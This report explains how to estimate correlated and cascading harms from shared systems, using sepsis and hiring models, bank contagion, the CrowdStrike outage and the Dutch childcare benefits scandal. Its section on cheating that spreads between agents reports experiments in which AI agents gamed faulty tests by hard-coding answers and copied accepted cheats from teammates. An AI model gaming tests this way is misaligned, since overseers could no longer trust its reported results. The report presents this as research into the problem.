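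Most real cases lie between these columns. If the shared model fails in 2% of years and local faults account for the rest of each hospital's 5% annual risk, all ten fail together in about 2% of years. The chance of all ten failing together depends almost entirely on how much of the risk comes from the shared cause.

Epic, an electronic health records company, distributed a model for predicting sepsis to many US hospitals. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) points out that each hospital inherited the same assumptions and alarm rules. When researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, they found that the model flagged only 33% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

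Results from one hospital system don't show how many others had the same problem. The paper also describes a model that detects pneumonia on X-rays. It did well at the hospitals that supplied its training data but worse at an outside network, partly because it had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from. A shared model can therefore fail in one place and work in another, so the 5% in the last row is a worst case. In *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026) want health systems to watch for correlated failures across institutions, but they call this the least mature of the five routes to harm in their framework.

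### Failures that cause more failures

Failures can also pass from one system to the next, as infections pass between people. A **branching process** describes this with a single number, R, which is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure causes R failures, which cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + ... = 1/(1 − R)

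In the invented case, 100 stopped payments led to 40 refusals of rent support, so R was 0.4 at the first step. If each refusal led other offices to make 0.4 further wrong decisions on average, and the pattern continued, the expected total would be 100/(1 − 0.4), or about 167.

As R approaches 1, small changes in R have a large effect on the total. The total per initial failure is 2 if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 20 if R is 0.95. If R is 1 or more, the formula gives no finite total, although a real cascade ends when there are no more systems to affect.

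The average size of a cascade is also hard to judge from only a few cases. Suppose R is 0.9 and the number of further failures each failure causes varies at random around that average, following a Poisson distribution. Then 41% of cascades end with the first failure and more than half involve no more than two, but a few very long ones bring the average up to ten. A safety team that had investigated only five cascades might easily conclude that cascades are always small.

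R is simple to estimate if a log records what caused each failure. If 20 of 60 failures started on their own and other failures caused the remaining 40, R is 40/60, or 0.67. But the model assumes that R is the same everywhere, although a records office that supplies data to 50 other offices is likely to spread far more failures than a clinic that supplies none.

### A network of institutions

Financial researchers deal with this by modelling each link separately. *DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) introduced a measure of how much of the economic value in a network could be affected if one institution got into trouble. A later paper, also called *DebtRank* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2015), derived a revised version from banks' balance sheets. In that version, if a borrower loses a tenth of its capital (what it owns minus what it owes), any loan to it loses a tenth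 of its value.

Imagine three banks. A and B each have £100 million of capital, and C has £20 million. B has lent A £40 million, C has lent B £10 million, and A has lent C £10 million. Then A loses £50 million on property:

| Round | What happens | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A loses half of its capital | £50 million |
| 1 | B's loan to A loses half of its value | £20 million |
| 2 | B has lost 20% of its capital, so C's loan to B loses 20% | £2 million |
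| 3 | C has lost 10% of its capital, so A's loan to C loses 10% | £1 million |

The original method would stop here because it lets each institution pass on distress only once. The total loss is £73 million, of which £23 million, or 10.5% of the banks' combined capital of £220 million, came from the links between them. Under the revised method, the calculation continues. A has now lost another 1% of its capital, so B's loan loses another £0.4 million, and the total eventually settles at about £73.5 million.

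Losses fade in this example because a loss that travels all the way round returns to A at 2% of its original size. For a larger network, Bardoscia and colleagues divide each loan by the lender's capital and put the results in a matrix. The size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue measures how much each round can magnify a shock. They prove that shocks die away if it is below 1. If it is above 1, even a small shock grows until at least one bank fails. The eigenvalue is roughly analogous to R, except that it takes account of which banks are linked to each other.

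When Bardoscia and colleagues applied the method to 183 European banks, their estimates of total losses were 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as the original method's. They also found that a 0.5% fall in the value of banks' outside assets led to losses three to six times as large as the direct effect. These figures depend on the rule for marking down loans. A bank that has lost a fifth of its capital may still repay its debts in full, so a lender that waits for repayment might lose nothing.

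An AI version of DebtRank could also underestimate the danger of losing a main system and its backup together. If a clinic can manage with either of two suppliers, losing one may do little damage, but losing both may close it. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) finds that the joint failure of two firms can do more damage than their separate failures combined. It also reports that DebtRank showed no such amplification for any pair of banks in a network of 19.

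To build an AI version, an evaluator could replace loans with the share of one office's decisions that rely on another office's data. The replacement for capital is less clear. The closest equivalent may be the number of decisions staff can check by hand before mistakes reach the public. Few organisations have measured this number.

Another approach infers dependence from market data, without a list of loans. In *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier start with value at risk, the loss that the financial system should exceed only rarely, such as 5% of the time. They then estimate how much it changes when a particular bank is in distress. If it is $100 billion when the bank is in its normal state and $130 billion when the bank is in distress, the bank's ΔCoVaR is $30 billion.

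The measure does not show whether one bank harmed another, because banks can also lose value at the same time for a shared reason, such as owning the same kind of mortgage. Adrian and Brunnermeier say it captures a bank's contribution to systemic risk only in a "noncausal sense". AI systems have no share price, but an evaluator could use failure logs similarly. If the housing office makes at most ten wrong refusals in 95% of normal weeks, and that limit rises to 40 in weeks when the agency's model is faulty, the housing office and the agency probably depend on each other or on something they share.

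### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Buying AI models from several companies gives less protection against common-mode failure if the models tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this tendency using existing results from two large sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions that each had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

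Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and design, so better models may offer less variety. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

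*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors in forecasting. It compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. Some models may have seen some of the answers in training, which could affect these figures.

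A standard formula converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent opinions:

equivalent number = N / [1 + (N − 1) × correlation]

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. A market of ten copies got 67.6% of questions right, no better than the 70.2% for a single copy. For three companies' models with a correlation of 0.78, the same formula gives about 1.2, so a hospital that asked all three for a second opinion might gain little over asking one.

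Correlated errors matter most to people who face many systems. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job description. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent (0.75^20). Because the job description was the same, some agreement would be reasonable even among careful human recruiters.

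The best real-world evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all screened applicants through the same company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each job used their results to decide whether to recommend them. Pymetrics reused the game results for up to 330 days, so one poor session could affect many applications.

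The models rejected 10% of the people who applied for four jobs from all four. They rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions had been independent, about 3% of these people would have been rejected from every job. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% received no recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues still found more complete rejections than chance would produce in a more careful comparison that used each job's own rejection rate. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies that did not all rely on one supplier.

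They then ran a sample of applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But applicants had to try 25 models related to the ones they had already faced before the chance of complete rejection fell below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

When a screening company rejects some candidates for every job, unemployment doesn't necessarily rise. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers firms that each hire their favourite candidate from those still available. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm, but they may not be the same ten people. One biased algorithm could put most of a minority group in the bottom ten, whereas 90 separate algorithms are much less likely to share the same bias. Counting only the number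 of unemployed people would miss this difference.

### What counts as too much agreement

All these comparisons need a baseline for how often independent systems would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline can change the result completely.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, half of them easy and half hard. Each model gets 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, so both score 60% overall. Even if neither model influences the other, they will get about 25 of the same questions wrong, almost all of them hard. Someone who looked only at their overall scores would expect 0.4 × 0.4 × 100, or 16, shared errors.

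Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two sets of questions that Kim and colleagues had used, this time adjusting for question difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the adjustment can remove too much of the correlation. Researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so if every model in the study has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found little correlation among them, but that correlation appeared to rise as they added other companies' models to the analysis.

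The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital planning for simultaneous failures should use the raw rate at which its systems fail together, since patients are equally at risk whether the cause is a shared supplier or a difficult case. A hospital deciding whether to pay for a second supplier should adjust for case difficulty, because a new model would probably do poorly on the hard cases too.

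### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Models can make the same mistake without any contact, but AI agents working in teams can also copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments to see whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It was told to report when a task was impossible, and not to write code that simply returned the answer needed to pass the test. Agents working alone broke this rule 7% of the time.

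Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's earlier work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because both teammates might have cheated simply because the problem was easy to cheat on. A later experiment avoided this by controlling what was in the record. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% and from 17% to 58% for two others.

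In one experiment, catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. An error log might list those 171 cheats as caught, although the method was still spreading through the record.

To study larger groups, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' code. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share cheating after three rounds was only 12%.

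The share of cheats grew by about 40% a round on average, but this figure is not R, because the same agent could cheat in several rounds and some agents cheated before any neighbour had. The spread also depended heavily on the task and the model. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. In the team experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so researchers should not use the 94% figure to model a setting such as a hospital. The results are still a good reason to test agents in teams as well as alone.

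### The cost of one faulty update

The best-studied example of the damage from a real common-mode failure did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed millions of computers running Microsoft Windows. Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights, and the failure disrupted hospitals, banks and shops. CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest US companies.

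Several firms published loss estimates within two weeks. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) explains how the company, which arranges insurance for insurers, reached its figure:

1. Search existing catalogues of simulated cyber disasters for similar events.
2. List how those events differ from the real one, for example in length or because they involve an attacker.
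3. Adjust them to fit the affected versions of Windows, CrowdStrike's market share, and the actual speed and length of the outage.
4. Keep only the kinds of insurance that an accident would trigger, mainly cover for interrupted business.
5. Calculate losses for moderate to extreme versions of the event.

Parametrix (2024), which monitors cloud services and sells insurance, concentrated on the Fortune 500. It put their average loss at $6 million for a manufacturer and $143 million for an airline. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) also estimated how much of the total insurers would cover. CyberCube, a risk analysis company, estimated losses for insurers worldwide, and Carrier Management (2024) reported a figure from the insurer Coalition. The results differ widely:

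| Source of estimate | What it covers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Direct losses of the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft | $5.4 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence, quoted by Guy Carpenter | Economic losses | $1–3 billion |
| CyberCube | Insured losses, standalone cyber insurance | $0.4–1.5 billion |
| Parametrix | Insured losses of the Fortune 500 | $0.54–1.08 billion |
| Guy Carpenter | Insured losses | $0.3–1 billion |
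| Coalition, quoted by Carrier Management | Total from the insurer's cyber model | $0.27–0.96 billion |

The highest figure is 20 times the lowest, mostly because the figures measure different things. Gorelick (2024) reported that insurance would not cover the vast majority of the damage. Business interruption policies typically start to pay only after 4 to 12 hours. If a policy covers only losses after the waiting period, a company that loses $100,000 evenly over ten hours would receive $60,000 with a four-hour wait and nothing with a 12-hour wait.

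Differences in scope don't fully explain the gap between the estimates. Guidewire Cyence's figure is for economic losses, but even its upper end is well below Parametrix's estimate for 500 companies alone. The two firms probably made very different assumptions about how many companies stopped work and for how long.

Better figures take time to appear. According to Artemis, a news service on insurance risk, the loss-reporting service PCS planned to collect data from insurers and calculate an industry total. Carrier Management reported that the rating agency Moody's had warned that settling the losses would be slow because cyber policies have no standard wording. A year after the outage, people in the industry told Insurance Insider US that the effect on insurers' finances had been negligible (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*). Insurers' finances are a poor measure of harm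 to anyone else, such as a patient whose operation was postponed.

### Losses without precedent

Guy Carpenter could start from events in a catalogue, but for an AI disaster unlike anything that has happened, assessors have to invent the event. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost. Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% respond.

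In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies where the plane hits, which buildings it affects and how long the cloud service takes to recover (up to 168 hours). Each insurer uses its own policies to estimate its losses, including damaged property and injured workers, and how much it, other insurers and the government would each pay. An outside organisation combines the estimates without naming the companies. In one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated losses came to more than $240 billion.

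An AI version might describe a faulty update to a model that hundreds of hospitals use. The benefits agency could run a small version by asking every office that receives its records what a month of wrong data would cost. Carpenter and colleagues argue that writing such scenarios would be useful even if the estimates were rough, because it would make people think about precautions. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

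A scenario estimate gives the loss if an event happens, but not its probability. A $10 billion disaster has an expected cost of $10 million a year if its annual chance is 1 in 1,000, and $100 million if it is 1 in 100. Nobody has the data to choose between those odds for an unprecedented AI failure. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that an AI disaster could be global and set off others, which a scenario with fixed limits would leave out.

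They argue that having nearly all insurers take part makes the results more reliable. That is true only if the insurers reach their answers separately. Moody's is developing a commercial tool for assigning losses in this exercise, and if most insurers buy it, several hundred answers could contain the same mistake. Those answers would then amount to far fewer independent estimates, as with the ten copies of one forecasting model.

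### When the links are guesses

The most serious weakness of all these models is that outsiders rarely know which systems depend on which. Financial researchers have had this problem for years. Battiston and colleagues studied 22 large borrowers from the US Federal Reserve during the financial crisis and found that, at its peak, many of them could each affect more than 70% of the value in the network. But the loans between these institutions were confidential, so Battiston and colleagues used the institutions' shareholdings in one another instead. They warned readers to treat the results with caution because the real network was unknown.

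Even less is public about AI. A hospital may not know which company's model runs inside a product it has bought. Bommasani and colleagues could study shared screening models only because pymetrics gave them its records. They found 142 pairs of employers that used at least one identical model, which applicants had no way to discover.

An assessor can show how much the missing information matters with a sensitivity test, which repeats the calculation with different plausible values. Suppose a regulator fears that at least five of the ten hospitals will fail at once, but doesn't know how many of them use the same model. If each hospital still has a 5% chance of failure, and the shared model is the only cause of failure for those that use it, the results are:

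| Hospitals sharing a model | Expected failures per year | Chance that at least five fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.006% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3% |
| 5 or more | 0.5 | 5% |

The chance varies by a factor of nearly 800, so publishing any one of these figures alone would be misleading. The regulator can also see from the test that it only needs to find out whether five or more of the hospitals use the same model, without mapping every connection between them.

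Networks need a slightly different test, because many patterns of links can fit the same totals. Bardoscia and colleagues knew how much each European bank had borrowed and lent overall, but not who had lent to whom. They generated 100 networks that matched the totals, ran the model on each, and reported the average and the range.

The three invented banks show why this is necessary. Suppose instead that B has lent £30 million to A and £10 million to C, A has lent £10 million to B, and C has lent £10 million to A. Every bank's total borrowing and lending is the same as before. If A again loses £50 million, the combined loss hardly changes, rising from about £73.5 million to £75 million, but C now loses 26% of its capital instead of 10%. In this case, the totals are enough to estimate the overall loss but not to decide which bank needs help.

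A sensitivity test covers only the possibilities its designers include. If an assessor had assumed that Google's and Writer's models were unrelated, varying the strength of the known links would not have revealed that they made almost identical mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the match by giving every pair of models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. A regulator could do the same with the products hospitals use, even if the suppliers refused to say which models those products contained.

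## A worked case: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The invented benefits agency has a real counterpart in the Netherlands, where the tax authority spent years wrongly reclaiming childcare benefit from parents. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. By the end of 2025 the state had spent about €6.9 billion on putting things right, and it expects to spend €11.6 billion in all, according to written answers published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). A self-learning model helped to choose whom to check, so people often call the case an AI scandal, but it is much less clear how much of the harm came from the model.

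### How small faults became large debts

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on their own estimate of their income and hours of care, and the tax authority settles the amount later. In 2013 a fraud involving other benefits made the news, and politicians pressed for tougher checks.

The tax authority used a risk model trained on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The model scored each new application, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

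Investigators also pursued whole childminding agencies they suspected of fraud and stopped payments to the agencies' customers. These parents came under suspicion because of the agency they used, regardless of any score the model might have given them.

Parents under suspicion had to prove all their childcare costs. If a signature was missing, or a parent had paid slightly less than their own share of the bill, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit, which could exceed €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. If officials also decided that a debt resulted from the parent's intent or gross negligence, they refused the parent an affordable payment plan. After questioning ministers and officials, a parliamentary committee titled its December 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice").

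### From files to people

An error count would begin with the applications that the model wrongly selected. The redress statistics don't include that number because officials assess claims by how the authority treated a parent, not by what first drew its attention to that parent.

The nearest available count is of parents whom the state has recognised as victims. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 people had applied and the state had recognised 43,753 of them, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). Officials first ran a quick test and later did a full assessment, which included the parent's own account. By March 2026, they had recognised 14,805 parents only after the full assessment, about a third of all recognised victims.

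The total may be too high. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). State secretary Sandra Palmen, who runs the redress operation, called this account incorrect and incomplete in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). The dispute partly concerns parents who lost their benefit for supposedly ignoring letters. Palmen points out that the surviving postal records show only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how the parent answered.

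Only repeating every full assessment would settle the matter, and Palmen refuses to do that because it would alarm parents and cause further delay. If NRC is right, at most 23,753 of those recognised are genuine victims. The total could also be too low, since applications closed at the end of 2023 and it excludes anyone who never applied.

Counting people instead of claims gives a total of about 190,000, or more than four for each recognised parent. The redress scheme has identified 122,715 children, including foster children and the children of partners and former partners. There is no single total for adults, but the tax authority lists 67,042 recognised parents, partners and former partners who owed it money, so the count should include at least that many adults.

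The set of harms that count is still changing. Children have received up to €10,000 each, which the ministry describes as a helping hand, not as damages. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, in a case the children had brought themselves. Eight days later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling in parliament (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

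### From the first demand to redress

The compensation depends partly on how long the harm lasted. The state pays parents 25% of the amount they lost, plus €500 for every half-year between the first adverse letter and the decision after the full assessment. Every file should therefore contain both dates, which an assessor could use to calculate the average duration and the longest waits.

The amounts paid are a poor substitute for those dates because of the €30,000 minimum. Suppose the authority wrongly reclaimed €8,000 from each of two parents, and one waited ten years for a decision while the other waited two years. Without the minimum, each would be due €8,000 plus €2,000, and a further amount for the wait. That amount would be €10,000 for the first parent and €2,000 for the second, bringing their totals to €20,000 and €12,000. With the minimum, both receive €30,000. The average payment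 was €40,418, but about 61% of recognised parents received no more than the minimum, so for most families the payment doesn't show how long they waited.

We can estimate part of the delay from the ministry's chart of applications and completed assessments. In early December 2021, 49,491 people had applied and officials had dealt with 5,333 of them, which left 44,158 waiting. If the numbers changed steadily between the dates on the chart, applicants waited a combined total of about 135,000 years from April 2021 to December 2025, an average of 1.9 years each. That total includes people the state later turned down and many others who had already received €30,000 after the quick test. It leaves out the years before April 2021, when most of the original damage occurred.

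### Debts, homes and health

Debt is the best-documented of the linked losses. The state has cancelled €1.06 billion that victims and their partners owed to public bodies. It has also paid private creditors €215.8 million on behalf of 15,502 parents, an average of nearly €14,000 per parent. Another 2,901 parents were already in formal or voluntary debt restructuring.

The scandal did not cause all of this debt. The state cancelled nearly all public debts from before 2021, whatever their cause, and student loans made up 45% of the total. Some parents may have borrowed to study because they had lost income, but many would surely have had student loans anyway. The scheme also generally leaves out money borrowed from relatives and friends unless there is a court judgment or a notarised deed. The €1.28 billion in cancelled and repaid debts therefore overstates some losses and understates others.

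There is much less information about homes, jobs and health. Parents can claim for such losses in a second stage. By June 2026 the Ministry of Finance had received more than 20,000 claims and expected about 26,000, which would be nearly three-fifths of recognised parents. But a claim can cover several losses, and it doesn't establish that the scandal caused them. In the scheme's individual calculation, the parent has to show that this link is plausible.

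The settlements give some idea of how large these losses can be. SGH, a foundation that hears parents' stories and calculates their losses, had reached 1,411 settlements after its pilot phase by the end of 2025. In 926 of them, the parent received more than €60,000 on top of the first payment. People with the largest losses have the most reason to claim, so these families were probably not typical, and multiplying such sums by 43,753 would exaggerate the total.

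| What an assessor might measure | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that the risk model wrongly selected | None in the redress statistics | Unknown |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 | Measured, but disputed |
| Children known to the scheme | 122,715 | Measured |
| Parents, partners and former partners | At least 67,000 | Estimated |
| Average time from first demand to redress | Dates should be in each file | Unknown |
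| Time spent waiting for a full assessment since April 2021 | About 135,000 years | Estimated |
| Public debts cancelled | €1.06 billion | Measured, but with mixed causes |
| Private arrears repaid | €215.8 million | Measured |
| Lost homes, jobs and health | More than 20,000 claims, each covering one or more losses | Unknown |
| Children removed from their families | 1,675 in an early count | Measured, but cause not established |

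An assessor could combine some of these figures into a burden, but only with invented severity weights, because the redress figures contain none. The weights and durations below are illustrations:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Parents harmed | 23,753 | 43,753 |
| Years of harm | 5 | 12 |
| Weight for a parent | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| **Parents' burden in weighted years** | **5,900** | **105,000** |
| Children's burden in weighted years | Not counted | 73,600 |
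| **Total** | **5,900** | **179,000** |

(The high case gives each of the 122,715 children a weight of 0.05 for 12 years.)

The high total is 30 times the low one, so neither should appear in a headline. The table is more useful for deciding what to investigate next. For parents alone, the weight changes the result by a factor of 4, the duration by a factor of 2.4 and the number of victims by a factor of 1.8. The number of victims, which NRC and the ministry dispute publicly, therefore affects the result least. Counting the children matters about as much, raising the high total by a factor of 1.7. An assessor could cheaply narrow the range for the duration by taking a random sample of files, without reopening any parent's case.

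### What the model did and what the rules did

The model affected who came under suspicion, but the recovery rules largely decided what suspicion cost them. Suppose that an authority checks 1,000 applications and finds small faults in 100 of those that a model selects, but in only 40 of those that it selects at random. Under the harsh rule each fault costs a family €10,000, and under a proportionate rule it costs €500:

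| | Whole benefit reclaimed | Only the disputed part reclaimed |
|---|---|---|
| Model selects | €1,000,000 | €50,000 |
| Random selection | €400,000 | €20,000 |

Replacing the model with random selection would reduce the sum reclaimed by 60%, and changing the rule would reduce it by 95%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap, as with the two offices that each caused all four evictions. Random selection would also harm some families whom the model would have left alone. These numbers are invented, but the model would matter more than the rule only if the rule were just slightly harsh or the model were extraordinarily good at finding faults.

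The ministry's own tests for unfair treatment concern the rules and the officials. To decide whether officials had been biased against an individual parent, assessors looked for any of five things:

- The authority stopped the benefit without assessing the parent individually.
- It asked for far too many documents.
- It ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- It noticed that something was missing but did not ask for it.
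- It refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

A parent can meet all five without ever having had a high risk score. The files therefore show what officials did after selecting someone, but they give little indication of how many of the 43,753 parents would have avoided harm without the model. The evidence doesn't justify calling all of them victims of an algorithm, or clearing the model because people made the final decisions. If the model sent more non-Dutch applicants to officials who then applied a ruinous rule, it changed who was harmed, even if the total number stayed the same.

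If the authority has kept the scores, an assessor could estimate the model's effect by comparing applications just above the cut-off for a manual check with those just below it. The two groups should have been nearly identical apart from the check. If 12% of families just above the cut-off later fell into serious debt, compared with 7% just below it, selection probably caused the extra five percentage points. That increase would be the joint effect of selection and the harsh rule, and the estimate would apply only to families near the cut-off, not to customers of the childminding agencies that investigators had chosen themselves.

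### Children removed from their families

The most serious allegation is that the scandal led to children being taken from their parents. In October 2021, a minister answered MPs' questions about a first count of more than 1,100 children removed from affected families (Dekker, 2021). GGZ Totaal, a trade publication on mental health care, later reported 1,675, of whom 555 had not returned home.

In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government explained that the figure rose because more parents had registered as victims since the first count and the statisticians had added the removals of 2021. The rise therefore does not mean that removals were accelerating. According to a further letter, removals had grown in proportion to the number of victims' children over three successive counts.

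Affected families were on average four times as likely to have a child placed under supervision or guardianship, according to the justice inspectorate (Inspectie JenV, 2023). That gap could have arisen because the scandal put families under strain, or because the authority's checks fell on families who were already poorer or in more difficulty.

The inspectorate asked the national statistics office, CBS, to separate the two explanations. CBS first checked whether, before the authority harmed them, these families already had more child-protection measures than a broad group of other families. It then compared affected families with similar ones to see whether the harm itself had led to extra measures.

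CBS found no evidence that the scandal had, on average, increased the chance of a measure. The inspectorate first made a stronger claim, that the analysis showed the scandal had not increased that chance. It later corrected its wording to match CBS's, but by then the government had repeated the stronger claim to parliament.

An invented example shows why the wording matters. Suppose 400 of 10,000 affected families had a child-protection measure, as did 400 of 10,000 similar unaffected families. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about 54 fewer affected families with a measure to 54 more. If the scandal had doubled the risk for the 500 worst-hit families, from 4% to 8%, it would have caused 20 extra measures, too few for a comparison of this size to detect.

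CBS also lacks youth-care figures from before 2015 and complete figures on removals that parents agreed to, sometimes under pressure. The comparison covered formal measures, so it cannot rule out an effect on those removals. The "unaffected" families may have included some victims whom the state had not yet recognised, which would make any real difference look smaller.

The result is still strong evidence against multiplying the number of removed children by the cost of a removal and attributing the total to the scandal. But because it is an average, it cannot show that the authority's demands played no part in a particular family's case. The inspectorate's second study, *Het kind van de rekening*, therefore examined the factors that led to child-protection measures for affected families.

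Reading individual files could also help, but the state has not done so for every family. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the files on all the removals will not be reassessed for now, although victims had been promised this. In Tweede Kamer's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), the government itself described a "stacking" of state interventions on these young people, beginning with the wrongful demands for money.

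### New harm from the redress scheme

Delays in a system meant to repair harm can prolong that harm. By law, the ministry has 12 weeks to decide on an objection that goes to an advisory committee, and can extend this once by six weeks. In the last four months of 2025, the committee alone took an average of 21 weeks after receiving the complete file. At the end of that year, 8,703 objections were still open.

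Parents can demand a penalty payment when a decision is late, and then go to court. By the end of 2025, the ministry had paid €59 million in penalties. Courts had set the ministry 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083 (79%). In June 2026, the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive.

The second stage, for lost homes, jobs and health, has been slower still. The ministry's plans for 2025 allowed for 14,000 settlements through SGH, but SGH reached just over 1,300. Palmen estimated that the older route, a committee that examines each parent's actual losses, would have taken another ten to twenty years to clear its queue. Parents can now use the ministry's online service, MijnHerstel, which can make an offer within a month, but four in five choose SGH. In September, SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675. These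 figures come from Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

At 300 a month, SGH would need two years to clear the 7,250 claims it had in July, even if no more arrived. The MP Moinat (2026), in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, put the wait before SGH takes up a claim at 180 days. The government wants every parent entitled to further compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. In October 2026 it told parliament that this target was under pressure (Tweede Kamer, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 2026). Each year of delay would cost the state alone about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

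Some of the losses are new. Parents whom the quick test missed kept paying off debts that the state would otherwise have taken over, and had to apply to get the money back. Families who moved abroad can lose social benefits there if the local authorities treat their compensation as income or wealth. The Dutch government has ruled out negotiating exemptions with each country. About 1,700 parents in 45 countries receive support from the scheme, half of them in Belgium.

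MPs also asked the ministry how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives. It replied that there was no quantitative answer. The ministry does measure satisfaction, and in the third quarter of 2025 parents gave the full assessment an average of 7.1 out of 10. That score doesn't measure recovery, because a parent can be pleased with a considerate caseworker and still be unable to work or sleep.

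### What the records could have shown at the time

An assessor could have detected the harm without waiting for the redress scheme or understanding the model. The tax authority knew how much it was reclaiming from each family, and its case files often showed what the family had done wrong. Dividing the amount reclaimed by the amount in dispute gives a simple warning sign. A parent who has to repay €10,000 because they cannot prove a payment of €200 has a ratio of 50. Under a proportionate rule, the ratio would be close to 1. A sample of a hundred files would probably have revealed the pattern.

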